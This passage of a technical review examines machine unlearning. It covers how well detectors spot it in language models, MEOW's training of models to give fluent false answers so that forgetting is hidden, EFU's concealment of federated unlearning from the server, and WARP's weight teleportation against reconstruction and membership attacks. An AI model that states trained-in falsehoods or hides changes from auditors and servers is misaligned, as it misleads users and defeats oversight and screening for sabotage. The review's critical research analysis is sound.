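| priyam_saha17 | 0.674 | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.356 |
| MALTO | 0.686 | 0.171 | 0.201 | 0.353 |
| Random labels in the right proportions | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Eraserhead | 0.703 | 0.127 | 0.156 | 0.328 |
| Ita-Lib | 0.646 | 0.064 | 0.222 | 0.311 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.766 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.285 |
| "Retained" every time | 0.780 | 0 | 0 | 0.260 |

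The best system barely beat random labels. On single facts, it scored 0.334 and 0.335 for the two model sizes, about the same as chance.

Savelli and colleagues conclude that retained facts are comparatively easy to detect, while forgotten and never-seen facts are hard to separate because unlearning makes a model respond as if it had never seen the data. The scores don't support the claim about retained facts. That class is the largest, and labelling every fact "retained" scores higher on it than any of the systems did.

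The errors do not show that the unlearning worked, either. The systems also did little better than chance at separating retained facts from never-seen ones. Unlearning cannot explain that failure, but weak detectors probably can. The teams had only about 900 labelled examples, and these contained questions but no answers, so a classifier could not check whether the model was right. The classifiers may also have learned names instead of signs of forgetting. When Munis and colleagues made sure that no person appeared in both the training and validation data, their classifier did much worse.

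Refusals may make forgotten people easier to identify, but the evidence is weak. Munis and colleagues' F1 score for forgotten people was about 0.20 on models that had learned to reply "I do not know", and between 0.14 and 0.20 on the others. This small difference is in the direction that Au and colleagues' results would predict.

Better detectors may not be enough, because privacy conflicts with proof of deletion. Yassine and colleagues point out that stronger unlearning leaves an outside auditor with less to detect.

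### Replacing refusals with false answers

A developer can avoid the refusal trace by training the model to give false answers. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Evasion to Concealment*, argue that stock refusals and nonsense look like deliberate suppression and invite attacks. Their method, MEOW, is meant to produce wrong answers that sound normal. Mou and colleagues also suggest that plausible alternatives might make unlearning harder to detect.

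The preprint *MEOW* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains the procedure. For each question the model should forget, another language model writes several false answers. If the true answer is that an author was born in Brussels, the false ones might name Lyon, Montreal and Porto. The developer then measures how readily the model already produces each false answer. To do this, the developer gives it the question with progressively longer openings of the answer and compares its continuations with the rest of the answer. The developer keeps the answers with the highest or lowest scores and fine-tunes the model on them in the ordinary way, without any retained data.

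Gu and colleagues tested MEOW on TOFU, which measures forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. A value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference. When Llama 2 had to forget 5% of the fictional authors, MEOW scored 0.87, NPO with retained data 0.46 and DPO 0.00. With 10%, the scores were 0.63, 0.29 and 0.00. MEOW lowered the model's general usefulness score from 0.62 to between 0.51 and 0.54, while DPO lowered it almost to zero in both cases.

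These results show that MEOW resembles retraining more closely than the other methods on one measure, but not that an attacker would fail to find the target. The published paper reports that MEOW resists Min-K%, a membership attack based on the least probable tokens in a text, but neither FUMA nor the search by Au and colleagues included MEOW. That search detects refusals, so it would probably miss a fluent false answer. An attacker who knows the facts about a public figure could instead look for the one question that the model gets wrong. An attacker with the weights may also find traces of the fine-tuning there.

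TOFU's authors are fictional, so a wrong birthplace harms nobody, and the benchmark cannot measure the effects of false statements about real people. If someone asks a developer to delete a record of an old debt, the model could end up describing a different and larger one. A false home address might belong to a stranger. Unlike "I don't know", a confident answer gives users little reason to check elsewhere. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so a developer who erases a true statement by training in a false one may breach another duty to the same person. A regulator who found the error would have trouble telling whether the developer had trained it in or the model had made a mistake.

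A retrained model might state falsehoods just as MEOW's does, because language models often invent answers about people they know nothing about. Gu and colleagues make the related point that DPO's refusals do not match how a retrained model responds. But if the developer has taught the model to admit ignorance, the retrained version would usually say that it doesn't know, and a confident false answer would be unusual.

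For some kinds of information, a uniform rule could conceal the target without having the model invent answers. If a model never gives out any private person's home address, an observer can't tell from its refusals who asked for theirs to be removed. However, the model also refuses harmless requests, and the rule doesn't help with facts that the model should state about most people, such as their profession.

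## Hiding unlearning from the server in federated learning with a penalty on parameter drift

In each round of federated learning, a central server sends the shared model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns the new weights. The server averages these into the next version, usually counting clients with more data more heavily. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) mentions the use of federated learning for next-word prediction on Google's keyboard and in a cancer-treatment project that links several American centres.

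The server holds every version of the shared model and normally sees what each client sends, so it is well placed to notice unlearning. *EFU* (Mohammadi, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2025), short for enforced federated unlearning, proposes a way for a client to remove data from the shared model without the server finding out. The method encrypts each client's weights and penalises parameter drift, which is how far the weights move during an update.

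### Why a client might hide a deletion

A client may want to remove a few samples, a whole class of data or everything it contributed. A hospital, for example, might have to remove one patient's scans after the patient withdraws consent. In some methods, the server does the unlearning, using stored updates from earlier rounds. In others, the client computes an unlearning update, because only the client has the data, and the server includes that update in the average. Either way, the server learns which client made the request and can delay or ignore it.

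The update can also reveal the deleted data. In *DRAUN*, Lamri, Alam and colleagues (2025) simulate a curious server that tries to reconstruct an image from the weights a client sends while unlearning it. Like other reconstruction attacks, the attack searches for an image whose simulated unlearning moves the weights in the same direction as the real update. The server isn't told which unlearning method the client used, so it simulates both plain gradient ascent and gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, and keeps whichever fits the real update better.

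The reconstructions of CIFAR-10 photographs had a structural similarity to the originals of between 0.61 and 0.85, where 1 means identical. In most tests, the client unlearned a single image and the server knew its label. When the client unlearned four CIFAR-100 photographs together, the reconstructions were noisier. A server could plausibly know the labels, since *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes how to infer them by comparing the weights from before and after unlearning.

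The server in *DRAUN* also knows when to attack, because the client has to submit a request first. A client that uses EFU makes no request and sends its unlearning update as if it were an ordinary one.

### How the encryption hides individual updates

With functional encryption, a decryption key reveals only the result of one particular calculation on the encrypted numbers, rather than the numbers themselves. In EFU, that calculation is the sum. Suppose three hospitals with equal amounts of data have values of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.24 for the same weight. The server receives the three encrypted values and a key that reveals only their total, 1.20. It can calculate the average, 0.40, but it can't see that one hospital's value was much lower than the others.

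Each client creates part of the key, and the server needs all the parts. The key works only on the complete set of updates from that round, so decryption fails if the server leaves one out, which is why the name includes "enforced". The server could presumably still discard the new average and keep the old model, but it can't exclude just one client's update.

Encrypting millions of weights separately would take too long, so EFU uses a shortcut from *EncCluster* (Tsouvalas, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by much the same team. The client groups weights with similar values and replaces each weight with the average of its group. With 64 groups, it encrypts only 64 numbers and adds a map that shows which group each weight belongs to. In the *EncCluster* experiments, which used 128 groups, this reduced encryption time from more than 325 seconds to about 2.

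The map is a weak point because the server can read it. Tsouvalas and colleagues acknowledge that it "holds crucial information about the client's model" and encode it to protect it from outsiders, but the server has to decode it to use it. In EFU, the client sends the map unencrypted.

A server might be able to estimate the encrypted numbers from this map. It knows the weights it sent out at the start of the round, and one round of training usually changes them only slightly. Averaging the old values of all the weights that a client put in one group should therefore come close to the group's encrypted average. Tsouvalas and colleagues argue that a server would have to try an enormous number of ways to match numbers to groups, but sorting the groups by their old values would seem to avoid most of that search. Neither paper tests this attack. The proof that the server can't tell learning from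 unlearning covers only the encrypted averages, not the map.

### Why the average can still reveal unlearning

The server has to decrypt the average, because that is the next version of the model. If ten clients have equal amounts of data and one moves a weight by 1 while the others leave it unchanged, the average moves by 0.1. If only two clients take part in the round, as in EFU's main accuracy tests, the average moves by 0.5. With two clients, a server that colludes with one of them can subtract that client's weights from the total and recover the other's, apart from the rounding that the grouping causes.

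The security guarantee in *EFU* holds only as long as the decrypted result does not itself reveal the difference between learning and unlearning. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a study of attacks on federated language models, found that a server with access only to combined updates could still extract information about the clients' data.

Other clients see each new version of the model too. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) studies a client that repeatedly sends valid updates to a simple shared classifier. By watching how the classifier changes, the client can recover summary statistics of data that someone else deleted. Encryption does not prevent such leaks, so EFU is designed to make the unlearning update resemble ordinary training.

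### The three parts of the unlearning loss

A client that wants to forget the data $D_u$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{UN} = -\mathcal{L}_{CE}(D_u) + \mathcal{L}_{CE}(D_u^{adv}) + \sum_j (1-\Omega_j)(\theta_j - \tilde\theta_j)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. It equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label.

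The first part of EFU's loss is plain gradient ascent on the forget set, which lowers the probability $p$ of the correct label without any natural limit. In *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this by minimising $-\log(1-p/2)$ instead, which falls from about 0.7 at $p=1$ to 0 at $p=0$.

**Training on adversarial examples.** Gradient ascent also damages the model's answers on other data, which could reveal the unlearning. To keep those answers stable, the client makes adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. For example, the client might alter a photograph of a cat until the model labels it a truck, then train the model to keep giving it that label during unlearning.

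The small changes contain features that the model associates with trucks, so the altered photographs can stand in for real photographs of trucks, which the client may not have, and help keep the boundaries between the classes where they were. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023) introduced this technique in *Learning to Unlearn* and made 20 altered versions of each CIFAR-10 photograph.

The third part, the **drift penalty**, compares every weight $\theta_j$ with its value before unlearning, $\tilde\theta_j$. It multiplies the squared change by $1-\Omega_j$, where $\Omega_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how important the weight is to the model's answers on the forget set. It therefore penalises a change to an important weight less than an equal change to an unimportant one. Suppose two weights have importance 0.9 and 0.1, and each moves by 0.2. The squared change is 0.04 for both, but the penalty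 is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 for the first and 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for the second, nine times as much.

### Measuring how important a weight is

The importance scores come from Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*. Their method measures how much the model's output would change if a weight changed slightly. For $N$ inputs $x_k$ and a model with output $F$, the score is

$$\Omega_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert F(x_k;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_j}\right|.$$

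For example, suppose a model multiplies the inputs (3, 1, 2) by the weights (1, 1, 0) and adds the results to get 4. The derivative of the squared output with respect to each weight is twice the output times the matching input, which gives scores of 24, 8 and 16. Cha and colleagues then rescale the scores within each layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which here gives 1, 0 and 0.5. The third weight still matters although its value is zero, because changing it would change the output.

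The formula needs no labels. Aljundi and colleagues designed it for models that learn one task after another and tend to forget the earlier ones. They compute each weight's importance $\Omega_j$ on the old task and multiply the weight's squared change by it, which protects the weights that the old task relies on. Cha and colleagues compute importance on the data to be forgotten and reverse the penalty, so unlearning can change the weights responsible for that data but must leave most others alone.

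### Other ways to limit drift

Developers first used drift penalties to protect the abilities that a model should keep. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made image generators forget twelve styles or objects one after another. With each request the weights moved further from the original ones, and the generators soon lost the ability to draw things that nobody had asked them to forget. They explain this with an upper bound on how much the retain loss $L$ can change:

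$$|L(\theta^*) - L(\theta^\dagger)| \le \lVert\nabla L\rVert\,\lVert\theta^*-\theta^\dagger\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\theta^*-\theta^\dagger\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta^*$ are the weights before and after unlearning, and $\nabla L$ and $H$ are the slope and curvature of the loss at the original weights. If the weights stay close to their old values, the loss on retained material can't change much. The bound is a reason to expect good retention, but it is irrelevant to whether an observer could detect the change.

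Lee and colleagues compare several ways to limit drift. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute changes and favours changing few weights. An L2 penalty adds up the squared changes and favours many small changes over a few large ones. Selective fine-tuning sets a hard limit by updating only the weights that matter most for the forgetting. All of these reduced drift and improved retention.

The penalty in EFU works like a soft version of selective fine-tuning. This table shows the cost of three possible changes to the two weights with importance 0.9 and 0.1:

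| Change to the two weights | L1 | L2 | EFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.144 |

The change with the lowest penalty under EFU moves only the important weight, but by the L2 measure it is twice as large as moving both weights by 0.2. So EFU's penalty doesn't simply minimize the total change, which a plain L2 penalty would do more directly.

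The experiments by Cha and colleagues show how well these additions protect retained accuracy. They made image classifiers misclassify a small number of training photographs and then tested them on the remaining ones:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 16 photographs forgotten | ImageNet, 256 photographs forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Gradient ascent alone | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| With adversarial examples | 69.7% | 43.7% |
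| With adversarial examples and the drift penalty | 85.8% | 65.3% |

Both additions helped a lot, though accuracy was still well below its starting level. The penalty can also be too strong. In another test, the team tried to correct a classifier's mistakes on 128 difficult photographs. The classifier learned 83% of the corrections without the penalty and only 9% with it.

### How well EFU forgets

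Mohammadi and colleagues tested EFU on CIFAR-10, on photographs of 30 people's faces (LFW) and on handwritten characters (FEMNIST). Ten clients trained a shared image classifier for 50 rounds. One client then unlearned some of its data over ten rounds, after which ordinary training resumed. These are the results for ResNet-18 when the client unlearned a tenth of the classes:

| Data | Remaining classes, retrained | Remaining classes, EFU | Forgotten classes, retrained | Forgotten classes, EFU |
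|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| LFW | 85.1% | 83.8% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| FEMNIST | 77.7% | 75.9% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

EFU forgot about as much as retraining did, except on the faces, and lost one to three points of accuracy on the remaining classes. A second, larger network gave similar results. But the retrained model's 13.7% on CIFAR-10 is surprising, because a classifier that has never seen a class should almost never choose it. Other clients may have kept some examples of that class.

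When the client unlearned random samples instead of classes, accuracy was between 0.9 and 1.7 points below retraining. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because the model would have been just as accurate if the server had ignored the deletion. The client removed only a tenth of its own data, which is about 1% of all the data if the clients hold similar amounts. Mohammadi and colleagues report no measure of forgetting for these runs, although these are the runs they use to test concealment.

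It is also uncertain how long the forgetting lasts. Pan and colleagues found that a shared model tends to move back towards its original state when the remaining clients continue to train it, and some of the forgotten information returns. Their method, FedOSD, corrects the later updates to prevent this, but ordinary training rounds in EFU have no such correction.

EFU can also encrypt updates from other unlearning methods. In one test, 30 clients had a model forget how to identify faces while it continued to classify them by gender. The table compares three methods with and without EFU. PGD keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their old values, and SGA-EWC has its own penalty based on the importance of each weight.

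| Method | Gender accuracy, alone | Gender accuracy, in EFU | Identity accuracy, alone | Identity accuracy, in EFU | EFU's drift penalty added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA-EWC | 93.5% | 93.7% | 19.5% | 19.3% | No |
| PGD | 94.8% | 94.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | Yes |
| FedOSD | 95.0% | 95.2% | 5.0% | 4.9% | Yes |

Mohammadi and colleagues credit the drift penalty with the small improvements in forgetting and retained accuracy. But SGA-EWC improved by about as much without the penalty, so the cause could be something else, including chance.

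When EFU is combined with FedOSD, the server has to compute an update that lowers the target client's influence while staying at right angles to every other client's gradient. This requires access to each gradient separately, which EFU's encryption is meant to prevent. Mohammadi and colleagues do not explain how the server can compute the update from the sum of the gradients alone.

### Testing whether the server would notice

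Mohammadi and colleagues looked for three signs of unlearning on CIFAR-10, with two of the ten clients each removing a tenth of their samples.

The first was drift in the shared model. The team computed the mean squared difference between the weights of consecutive rounds and divided it by the highest value in the run, which occurred early in training. During unlearning, the drift stayed within 10% of this peak, with no spikes around round 50, when unlearning began.

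Comparing the drift during unlearning with its early peak favours the method, because a model changes most when training begins and much less once it has converged, and the team started the unlearning only after convergence. A server would naturally compare round 51 with rounds 45 to 50. If the drift were 100 at the peak, 1 just before the unlearning and 8 during it, it would have risen eightfold while staying below 10% of the peak. Such a large jump is unlikely because the graph shows no visible spikes, but a rise from 1 to 2 would be hard to see on a scale that goes up to 100. Squaring also makes the drift look smaller, since 10% of the peak in squared terms is about 32% of it in distance.

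In the second test, the team compared how long clients took to compute their updates and found no noticeable difference between learning and unlearning. They call this a test of "behavioral-level detectability", but it measures only run time. They did not test whether the model's answers reveal the unlearning, although the adversarial examples are meant to keep those answers steady.

Ordinary and unlearning rounds took similar amounts of time, although clients made one pass over their data in ordinary rounds and five during unlearning. This may be because unlearning used less data. Five passes over the 10% being removed process half as many samples as one pass over all the data. If each sample also comes with one adversarial version, the total is the same as in an ordinary round. A client that removed 1% of its data would then finish about ten times faster than usual, and one that removed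 half would take five times as long. The similar run times may therefore depend on the choice of 10%, though clients could probably hide any difference by waiting or doing dummy calculations.

The third test measured message size. EFU's compressed messages stayed about the same size, while PGD's grew during unlearning because its updates were harder to compress. EFU always sends 64 encrypted numbers, so only the map's size can change. Mohammadi and colleagues note that the map may become more varied during unlearning but compresses well. However, the server can read the map, so it could count how many weights change groups from one round to the next.

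In the experiments, clients that withdraw all their data drop out after unlearning because they have nothing left to train on, and the server can detect their absence.

### Signs that these tests could miss

A server operator trying to find unlearning would probably train a detector. They could simulate many federated rounds with and without unlearning, then train a classifier to tell the resulting changes in the shared model apart. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test against such a detector. They showed that three simple measurements look normal, which is much weaker evidence that the unlearning is hidden than a trained detector's failure would be. The classifiers of Chen and colleagues recognised language models unlearned with RMU even when the models' answers looked fluent.

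The team also did not repeat the concealment tests without the drift penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty hides anything. Averaging over the clients would shrink the change even without the penalty, and each of the two clients removed only a little data. Running the same tests with no penalty, a plain L2 penalty and EFU's penalty would show how much each penalty contributes to concealment.

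The penalty might even create a pattern of its own, because it steers the change towards the weights that matter most for the forgotten data. In a model with 10,000 weights, for example, an ordinary update might move every weight by 0.01, while an unlearning update moves 100 of them by 0.1 and leaves the rest alone. The mean squared change is 0.0001 in both cases, so the drift test gives the same result for both. But the largest change is ten times bigger in the unlearning update, and a server could easily check for that.

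This is possible, but no one has observed it in EFU. Updates from other clients would blur the pattern, which might be weak to begin with. If a few weights in a layer have far higher importance than the others, rescaling leaves most scores near 0, and the penalty treats almost all the weights alike, as L2 does. Even so, small drift does not guarantee concealment, since methods such as TRACER depend only on the direction of the change.

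The model's answers could also reveal the unlearning. Cha and colleagues continue unlearning until the model misclassifies every photograph in the forget set. They deliberately don't try to match a retrained model, which would still classify most of those photographs correctly. Someone who has the deleted photographs, or very similar ones, could therefore notice that the unlearned model does unusually badly on them. EFU uses the same loss, but without accuracy figures for the forgotten samples, we can't tell how far its models fall below a retrained model's accuracy.

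### A server that can't see updates can't screen them

Hiding updates from the server also protects clients who want to sabotage the model. *BackFed* (2025), a set of benchmarks for attacks on federated learning, describes several defences that depend on seeing individual updates. Some check whether a client's updates are consistent from round to round, while others give less influence to clients whose updates look suspiciously alike. These defences would not work as designed if the server saw only the sum of the updates.

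Unlearning makes the problem worse because a legitimate unlearning update is meant to make the model worse at something. A client would send messages of the same form whether it ran gradient ascent on its own patients' scans or on data that everyone else depends on. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* cites evidence that requests to unlearn samples that were never in the training data can destroy a model's accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that clients carry out unlearning correctly, and Tsouvalas and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their analysis.

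Nguyen and colleagues argue that the remaining clients should also be able to check that someone else's deletion has left their contributions intact, and that the server should help verify unlearning that happens on a client's device. A server that doesn't know about the deletion can't help verify it or document it for a regulator. EFU's encryption proves that the server included the client's update, but not that the update made the model forget anything.

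The server can still test each new averaged model on its own data and reject it if it performs badly. But the test would not identify which client had caused the damage, and rejecting the model would also undo any genuine deletion made in the same round.

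## Moving the weights without changing what the model computes

EFU's drift penalty discourages large changes to the weights. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues instead propose that a developer who makes a model unlearn something also move its weights far from their old values, in ways that barely affect its answers. This is meant to defend against an attacker who has the weights from before and after the unlearning and subtracts one set from the other. If most of the difference has nothing to do with the deleted data, the subtraction should reveal less about that data.

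### Why the difference leaks

The argument starts from how close an unlearned model stays to the original. Most approximate methods take small steps and train on retained data at the same time, so the difference between the two versions is roughly

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\,(g_r - \alpha\, g_f).$$

Here $g_f$ is the gradient of the training loss on the forgotten example, $g_r$ is the average gradient on some retained examples, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the forgetting. An attacker who can filter out $g_r$ is left with a multiple of $g_f$ and can search for an input that produces it. For linear regression, the attack in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) recovers deleted records almost perfectly.

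Reconstruction attacks usually rely on the direction of the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, rather than its size. Moving the weights therefore helps against them only if the move adds a change unrelated to the forget set.

Maheri and colleagues also blame large gradients for exposing forgotten data. In their tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the larger a forgotten photograph's gradient in the original model, the easier it was to identify after unlearning. This is only a correlation. Unusual photographs may have large gradients and also be the ones a model memorises, so shrinking the gradient by other means would not necessarily make them harder to identify.

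### A symmetry in two weights

Take a network with one hidden neuron, which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight $w$, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies what remains by a second weight $v$:

$$f(x) = v\,\max(0,\, wx).$$

The middle step is the ReLU activation function, common in image networks. With incoming weight $w = 2$, outgoing weight $v = 3$ and input $x = 1$, the output is 6. Doubling the incoming weight to 4 and halving the outgoing weight to 1.5 gives 6 again, and the outputs also match for every other $x$. The weights, however, have moved a distance of 2.5, from (2, 3) to (4, 1.5).

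A weight-space symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rescaling rule for ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. The number can differ between neurons. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this fails for activation functions such as tanh, whose output doesn't grow in proportion to the input. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections preserves the function for any activation.

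*Neural Teleportation* (2020), which gave such moves their name, extends rescaling to other activation functions by also changing the function from $f(z)$ to $\tau f(z/\tau)$. For tanh, this would reveal the rescaling, because anyone with the model could read $\tau$ from its activation function.

Rescaling also changes the gradients. At $x = 1$, the gradient of the output is $v$ with respect to $w$, and $w$ with respect to $v$. Its squared length is 3² + 2² = 13 before the move and 1.5² + 4² = 18.25 after it. Rescaling can reduce it to 12 at most, when both weights are about 2.45. The original weights were already close to that minimum, so a large move in this network raises the gradient. *Neural Teleportation* similarly found that its moves made the loss landscape around a network sharper. A developer who wants both distance and small gradients has to choose the move carefully.

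### What WARP optimises

WARP looks for a move $T$ that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x;T(\theta)),y)\big\rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\,\lVert T(\theta)-\theta\rVert^2,$$

on condition that the loss on the retain set rises by no more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The first term shrinks the gradients on the forget set, and the second rewards distance from the old weights, with $\beta$ setting its importance. The published sensitivity tests do not vary $\beta$, so it is unclear how much each term contributes.

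Maheri and colleagues use random rescaling only for their experiments on reconstructing images. Their main method is a looser one, which they alternate with ordinary unlearning steps:

1. Run some retained examples through the model and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of those inputs, typically enough to cover 95% to 99% of their variation.
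3. Compute the gradient of the objective and remove the part that acts on those directions.
4. Move the weights along what is left, and undo the step if the retain loss rises too much.

Suppose the third coordinate of a layer's input is zero for every retained example. The developer can then change the weights that multiply this coordinate without changing the model's output on those examples. But a forgotten or new example with a nonzero third coordinate will get a different output. Rescaling, by contrast, preserves the model's answers on all data.

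Rescaling a finished model's weights changes none of its outputs, so it cannot hinder an attacker who sees only outputs. Any protection against such an attacker must come from changes in what the model computes, or from how moving the weights affects later unlearning steps.

### The attacks and their results

The attacker knows the unlearning method and its settings, and tries to tell forgotten examples from examples that were never in the training data. In the main tests, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had to unlearn about 1% of its training data.

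The black-box attack, U-LiRA, uses 64 shadow models with ten forget sets each. For a given photograph, it fits one bell curve to the confidence of models that learned and then unlearned the photograph, and another to the confidence of models trained without it, then checks which curve better fits the target model's confidence. The shadow models use WARP, so the attack accounts for the defence. It needs outputs from only the unlearned model.

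The white-box attack computes the photograph's gradient in both versions of the model and subtracts one from the other. It then compares the result with the same difference for 1,000 photographs from outside the training data. If those differences average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a photograph that scores 0.40 is six standard deviations above the average. The real attack does this over many weights at once.

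The team's project page, *Weight Teleportation for Attack-Resilient Unlearning Protocols* (2026), lists the AUROC of both attacks for six unlearning methods. The first number in each cell is without WARP and the second is with it.

| Unlearning method | Black-box attack | White-box attack | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.545 → 0.516 | 0.642 → 0.614 | 80.8% → 79.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.543 → 0.526 | 0.700 → 0.657 | 81.5% → 81.3% |
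| PGU | 0.636 → 0.631 | 0.659 → 0.533 | 80.4% → 80.8% |
| SalUn | 0.572 → 0.565 | 0.721 → 0.705 | 80.2% → 80.3% |
| SRF-ON | 0.509 → 0.506 | 0.670 → 0.629 | 81.4% → 81.1% |
| BadTeacher | 0.725 → 0.661 | 0.938 → 0.907 | 81.6% → 81.8% |

WARP weakened both attacks on every method with little loss of accuracy, but most of the improvements were modest. In their abstract, Maheri and colleagues claim reductions in the attacker's advantage of up to 64% for black-box and 92% for white-box access. The 64% is for NegGrad+, where the attack's AUROC was only 0.045 above chance without WARP and 0.016 above chance with it. This reduction also came with the largest loss of accuracy. When they compared the most accurate settings of NegGrad+ with and without WARP, the reduction was about 18%. The 92% does not follow from the published scores. The largest white-box reduction in those scores is 79%, for PGU,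 where the AUROC fell from 0.159 to 0.033 above chance. For the other five methods, the reduction was between 7% and 24%.

The photographs that the models had memorised most strongly remained exposed even with WARP. On the top 1%, the black-box attack still scored 0.875 against PGU, 0.865 against BadTeacher and 0.826 against SalUn. WARP worked better on a vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet and unlearned with NegGrad+. With false alarms limited to 1%, the white-box attack found 18% of the forgotten images without WARP and 7.5% with it.

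The team also compared WARP with adding random noise during unlearning. Enough noise to bring the black-box score down to 0.523 also reduced accuracy to 68%. But this is a weak comparison, because even with the least noise, the method's accuracy (79.8%) and attack score (0.650) were both worse than those of NegGrad+ with no defence.

Maheri and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 forgotten ImageNet photographs, one at a time, from a ResNet-18 that had unlearned them with NegGrad+. Their attack first takes the weight difference and removes the directions that are still prominent in the unlearned model's gradients. These directions mostly belong to retained data. Random rescaling raised the average squared error of the recovered pixels from 0.10 to 0.21. The pictures were poor even without rescaling, which lowered their structural similarity to the originals from 0.12 to 0.08.

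### Can an attacker undo the move?

An attacker who knows that the developer rescaled the neurons could try to reverse the rescaling. Maheri and colleagues tested an attack of this kind that searches for the deleted image and all the scaling factors together. When the factors were close to 1, it recovered much better images than the ordinary attack. Its advantage disappeared as the factors became more varied, and it did no better at the spread used in the main reconstruction tests.

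But the attacker doesn't have to search for the factors, because the two sets of weights nearly reveal them. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (3, 4). Unlearning changes them to (3.04, 3.97), and the developer then doubles them to (6.08, 7.94). The attacker estimates the factor by finding the multiple of the old weights that best fits the new ones:

$$\frac{3\times 6.08 + 4\times 7.94}{3^2+4^2} = 2.$$

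Dividing by 2 and subtracting the old weights gives (0.04, −0.03), the change that unlearning made. The result is exact because unlearning didn't change the length of the weight vector. The attacker would mistake a change in length for rescaling, but that would lose only one number per neuron, and a neuron can have thousands of incoming weights. To undo the rescaling throughout the network, the attacker can start at the input, whose scale is fixed, and work layer by layer. This would be harder if the developer had alternated many random rescalings with unlearning steps, because the attacker would see only their combined effect.

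Research on other problems suggests that this would work. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes how to convert ReLU networks to a standard form that removes differences in scale exactly and differences in neuron order approximately. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that hide a stolen model's watermark, a signature in its weights, by reordering and rescaling neurons and adding dummy ones. The paper's method removed the dummies and matched the watermarked weights to the clean model's in every reported test on four image networks, usually in less than a minute. Those weights had not changed in any other way, but someone attacking WARP has to preserve a small real change. The method also does not rewrite attention layers, so the result does not extend to transformers.

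WARP's main method might be easier to filter. Its moves avoid the directions that retained data uses, so an attacker with similar data could estimate those directions and examine only the part of the weight difference that acts on them. In the three-coordinate example, the attacker would ignore the weights for the third coordinate. This would lose whatever the forgotten example contributed there, but forgotten photographs usually resemble retained ones, so much of the signal should remain. Maheri and colleagues test neither this filter nor the direct estimate of the scaling factors.

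Their explanation of why rescaling works is also incomplete. They argue that it adds a component to the weight difference that is nearly at right angles to the gradients of individual examples, which lowers the cosine similarity with the true forget gradient. If the added component $s$ were exactly at right angles to every candidate's gradient $g$, then

$$\cos(\Delta\theta + s,\; g) = \frac{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\theta+s\rVert}\,\cos(\Delta\theta,\, g).$$

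Every candidate's score would shrink by the same factor, so the attacker would still choose the right candidate. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 might become 0.09 and 0.05. The protection must therefore come from the overlap that remains, which can be large when the move is large, or from the way rescaling distorts the gradient.

The mathematical guarantee has a similar gap. Maheri and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that random rescaling raises a lower limit on the attacker's reconstruction error. They acknowledge that a higher limit doesn't prove the smallest achievable error rises. The proof also models an attacker who sees a gradient multiplied by unknown random factors. In their threat model, the attacker has the rescaled weights too, and these contain evidence of those factors.

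### A large move is itself a trace

Even if displacement hides what the developer removed, it may show that the developer did something unusual, because ordinary training rarely moves a model's weights far while barely changing its answers.

Rescaling leaves a more specific sign. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that for ReLU networks trained with infinitely small steps,

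$$\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$$

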